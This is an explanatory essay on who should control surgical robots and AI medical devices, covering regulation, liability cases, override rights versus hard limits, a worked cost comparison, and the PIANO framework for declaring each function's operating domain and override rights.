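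Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, called for better regulation of such systems. The journal's announcement, *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*, states that regulators currently authorise technologies in the form in which companies submit them. This description omits change plans, which already allow some learning after authorisation. Software that learns from overrides is a harder problem. Its change plan would have to state how far learning could move a warning or a confidence threshold, or nobody could tell whether a new version was still within the plan.

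State medical boards license clinicians. Lenworth Jacobs, a trauma surgeon in Connecticut, pointed out that operating remotely on patients in other states would require licences for those states. In a viewpoint for the American College of Surgeons, he cites a London surgeon who removed the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away, and asks who is accountable when an operation crosses a border (Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*).

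A hospital can restrict which machines a licensed surgeon uses. Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, must specify which operations each surgeon may perform, based on her competence. A hospital can therefore require supervised cases before she uses a robot alone. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington State's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon about the risks of the da Vinci surgical robot. A hospital needs to know those risks to decide which surgeons may use it.

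### Who may change each rule

| Rule | Who may change it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's preference | The clinician | Hospital rules, the machine's limits and the duty of care to the patient |
| Hospital rule, such as a pump's drug library | The responsible committee | Device instructions and the law |
| Built-in limit | The manufacturer | A new submission to the regulator, unless the change is minor or an authorised plan covers it |
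| List of permitted users | The hospital | Professional licences and any training the regulator requires |

A surgeon who finds a built-in limit too strict can stop using the machine, complain to the manufacturer or take part in a study of a different limit. She should not ask the hospital's engineers to unlock it. In the EU, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. Hospitals are not well suited to redesigning robots, even though the Omnibus requires the original manufacturer to give them documentation, known failure modes and technical access in most such cases.

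### Working outside the labelling

American doctors may use a legally marketed device in ways its label does not cover, because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. If the patient is harmed, a court will usually ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have done the same. The label is evidence on that question but is rarely conclusive.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a doctor was using a balloon catheter to widen a patient's heavily calcified coronary artery. The catheter's label advised against using it in such arteries and gave a maximum pressure of 8 atmospheres. The doctor inflated the balloon to 10 atmospheres and it burst. The patient needed emergency bypass surgery and sued the manufacturer. The US Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device barred his state-law claims about its design and labelling.

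The limit on the label did not stop the doctor from using more pressure. A valve that opened at 8 atmospheres would probably have prevented the rupture, but it would also have stopped a doctor with good reason to use 9. By approving a hard limit, the FDA can restrict how doctors use a machine in a way that labelling cannot.

The ruling protects manufacturers whose devices went through the FDA's full approval process, as SEDASYS did. It generally gives much less protection to manufacturers of devices cleared through the 510(k) process, such as HYDROS. Patients with similar injuries can therefore have different claims against the manufacturer, depending on which process the device went through.

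European hospitals will have less freedom with high-risk AI devices. Article 26 of the AI Act requires them to take measures to ensure that staff follow the instructions for use. A surgeon may have a good clinical reason to depart from those instructions, but the hospital could breach the Act if she does, regardless of whether national law permits her decision.

Jacobs listed the surgeon, hospital, manufacturer and programmer as those who might be accountable when an automated operation goes wrong, and left the question open. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, proposed a more specific test for the surgeon, who might be responsible if she failed to supervise properly and better supervision could have prevented the harm. If she did what her role required, responsibility may lie with someone else.

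This test is fair if supervision was possible. If a robot gives a surgeon half a second to notice an error and press a pedal, she has little real control over the result. Ficuciello and colleagues also wanted patients to know, before consenting, what power their surgeon has to override the robot. Jacobs argued that patients should also know who or what is performing the operation and who will be accountable.

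### The case for letting the clinician decide

Ficuciello and colleagues borrowed the idea of meaningful human control from debates about autonomous weapons. Such control requires more than pressing a button whenever a light comes on. They argued that when a robot corrects or blocks a surgeon's movement, she needs to be able to override the robot, with enough time and information to judge whether she should.

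One reason to let a surgeon override a robot's limits is that engineers cannot foresee every patient's anatomy. They can test a boundary on many bones and still not anticipate one deformed by repeated bleeding. If the robot refuses, the surgeon can sometimes put it aside and work by hand, as teams did with ROBODOC. That works for a knee, but she may have no other way to finish an operation on the tiny vessels that Ficuciello and colleagues discussed, where a robot may work at or beyond the limits of a human hand.

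A second reason is that it seems unfair to blame a surgeon for a result she could not control. Defenders of hard limits can answer that a limit takes away only some choices. A radiation oncologist remains responsible for the treatment plan even though she cannot run the beam with the door open. But this answer works only if lawyers and hospitals accept that the manufacturer is responsible for harm caused by an unreasonable limit.

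Surgeons also want room to improve their methods. In a commentary on the article by Granados and colleagues, Singh and Kavoussi argued that AI could standardise surgery and improve outcomes, but that surgeons should still be able to innovate and develop the judgement to oversee autonomous systems. After the first Aquablation trials, for example, surgeons improved how they controlled bleeding.

A large change, such as doubling a maximum dose, belongs in a study, where an ethics committee reviews the risk and researchers record the results. Someone who favours strict limits could argue that the same is true of all new methods, but surgeons also make many small adjustments during ordinary operations, and few of these would ever become a study. Singh and Kavoussi's point about judgement is harder to answer, because a surgeon who never works outside a machine's limits may not learn to recognise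 when those limits are wrong.

### The case for limits that bind

Hard limits work even when the clinician is tired or in a hurry. A warning often fails to stop someone who is used to dismissing it, as happened with the Therac-25. A tired clinician may be sure of a decision she would reject after a night's sleep, so her confidence is a poor test of whether the machine should carry it out.

In another commentary on the Granados article, Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University argued that patient safety requires models of the individual patient that keep the robot within protective boundaries. He also wanted surgeon and robot to share an understanding of the situation and communicate the clinical intent clearly. Boundaries around a patient's own arteries are better than one depth for everybody, but, as with Mako, they can be in the wrong place.

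Defenders of limits can reply that the surgeon should then stop and correct the model instead of forcing her way past the boundary. She usually has time to do that when working on bone, but she may not when an artery is bleeding.

Jacobs called for surgery to follow aviation, which became much safer through common standards, training and certification. Aviation's example is better evidence for such standards than for hard limits. Airbus's computer-controlled airliners normally prevent pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing's 777 lets pilots exceed similar limits by applying more force to the controls. Both approaches have long been in service, so a common safety culture does not determine whether the pilot or the computer should have final authority.

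Jacobs also overstated how far surgical robots had advanced, which accounts for some of his urgency. He wrote that robot-assisted surgery had reached level 4 and that robots had removed gallbladders autonomously. But Lee and colleagues found no cleared robot above level 3, and SRT-H did only part of the operation, on dead tissue. There is still time to write standards before level 4 robots treat patients.

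Ficuciello and colleagues went further by asking whether a robot might sometimes act without any veto from the surgeon, for example to stabilise a patient with a bleeding aneurysm faster than a person could. They called this "restricted unconditional autonomy", placed it between levels 3 and 4, and acknowledged that no such system existed.

The proposal goes well beyond a hard limit, because the robot would carry out a treatment that nobody could stop. It would also be hard to reconcile with the stop control in Article 14. A better arrangement, which was also considered, is for the robot to start by default while the surgeon keeps a brief chance to veto. Giving her the veto loses little even if she has no time to use it.

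### When a hard limit is worth its cost

The dispute depends partly on how often a request beyond the limit is a mistake. Let *p* be the share of such requests that are dangerous, *D* the harm when one goes through, *B* the harm from blocking a justified request, and *c* the share of dangerous requests that a warning would stop. If warnings do not deter justified requests, a hard limit does less harm than a warning when

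*p* × (1 − *c*) × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

In this invented example, clinicians make 1,000 requests that exceed a machine's safety limit. A warning stops 30% of the dangerous requests, and each dangerous request that goes through does 20 units of harm.

| Situation | Harm with no limit | Harm with a warning | Harm with a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dangerous requests, and blocking a justified one does 1 unit of harm | 1,000 | 700 | 950 |
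| The same, but blocking does only 0.5 units because staff can work by hand | 1,000 | 700 | 475 |
| 200 dangerous requests from tired staff, and blocking does 1 unit | 4,000 | 2,800 | 800 |

In the first case a warning is best. A hard limit becomes better if the clinician has a good alternative or makes more mistakes. The second row also assumes that staff reconsider a dangerous request, because the limit protects nobody if they switch to manual control and carry it out anyway.

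The published SEDASYS results lack the numbers needed for this comparison. A manufacturer that logged each refusal and had clinicians review a sample afterwards could estimate *p* and justify or change the limit. Without such evidence, hard limits are easiest to defend where clinicians almost never have a good reason to exceed them.

### Declaring the rights for each function

*The robotic PIANO*, a review published in October 2026, proposes that developers declare seven things about every automated function: its operating domain (where and for what it is meant to work), the conditions it requires, its uncertainty, its failure modes, the handover plan, the override rights and the accountable supervisor.

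The name stands for phase-specific control, interface fidelity, agency allocation, neuromotor integration and orchestrated teamwork. Agency allocation covers who may start, veto, take over or rescue a task. The review argues that control should move to the person or machine that handles a task best and can recover from failure, whether or not the task has traditionally belonged to the profession. A machine could therefore gain authority over a function if it performed better within the declared domain and handed back control safely.

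The HYDROS water jet is a good function to try the declaration on. Most of the answers below come from what PROCEPT, the FDA and surgeons have made public.

| Item | Possible declaration for one pass of the jet |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Prostate tissue inside the authorised plan, up to 225 degrees and 24.3 mm deep |
| Required conditions | Handpiece locked in place, landmarks checked, plan authorised |
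| Uncertainty | Expected error of each suggested landmark, which PROCEPT's public summaries do not give |
| Failure modes | Misplaced landmark, moved handpiece, unclear ultrasound picture |
| Handover plan | Surgeon stops the jet, seals vessels and finishes by hand if necessary |
| Override rights | Surgeon can move landmarks before the cut, and change the power or stop the jet during it |
| Accountable supervisor | The urologist who authorised the plan |

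The exercise is useful because it reveals that the error figure is missing, and the manufacturer would have to supply it. A hospital would also learn from the declaration, before buying the machine, that someone in the room must be able to cauterise.

However, "override rights" is too broad a heading. A company could truthfully write that the surgeon can override the robot without mentioning that she cannot exceed the maximum depth. The declaration should list each limit separately, with who can exceed it during the procedure and who can change it afterwards. For the depth limit, PROCEPT would write that nobody can exceed it during the procedure and that PROCEPT can change it afterwards.

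Rights can also change during an operation. In the review's example, a surgeon at the console sews while the assistant beside the patient controls suction, emergency access and the stop function. If the patient starts to bleed briskly, the assistant may have to take over authority at once, or the team may have to switch to another method of surgery. A declaration for HYDROS would similarly need separate entries for the minutes when the jet is running and for the bleeding that follows.

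Naming an accountable supervisor on a form would not bind a court, and nobody has yet validated the PIANO framework, as the paper proposing it acknowledges. The paper suggests first interviewing surgeons, nurses, engineers and patients, then checking whether different observers apply the framework consistently. In a simple first trial, a manufacturer and a hospital team could separately complete the declaration for the same machine. Any difference in their answers about who can stop the machine, or who takes over afterwards, would be worth resolving before the machine treats its first patient.
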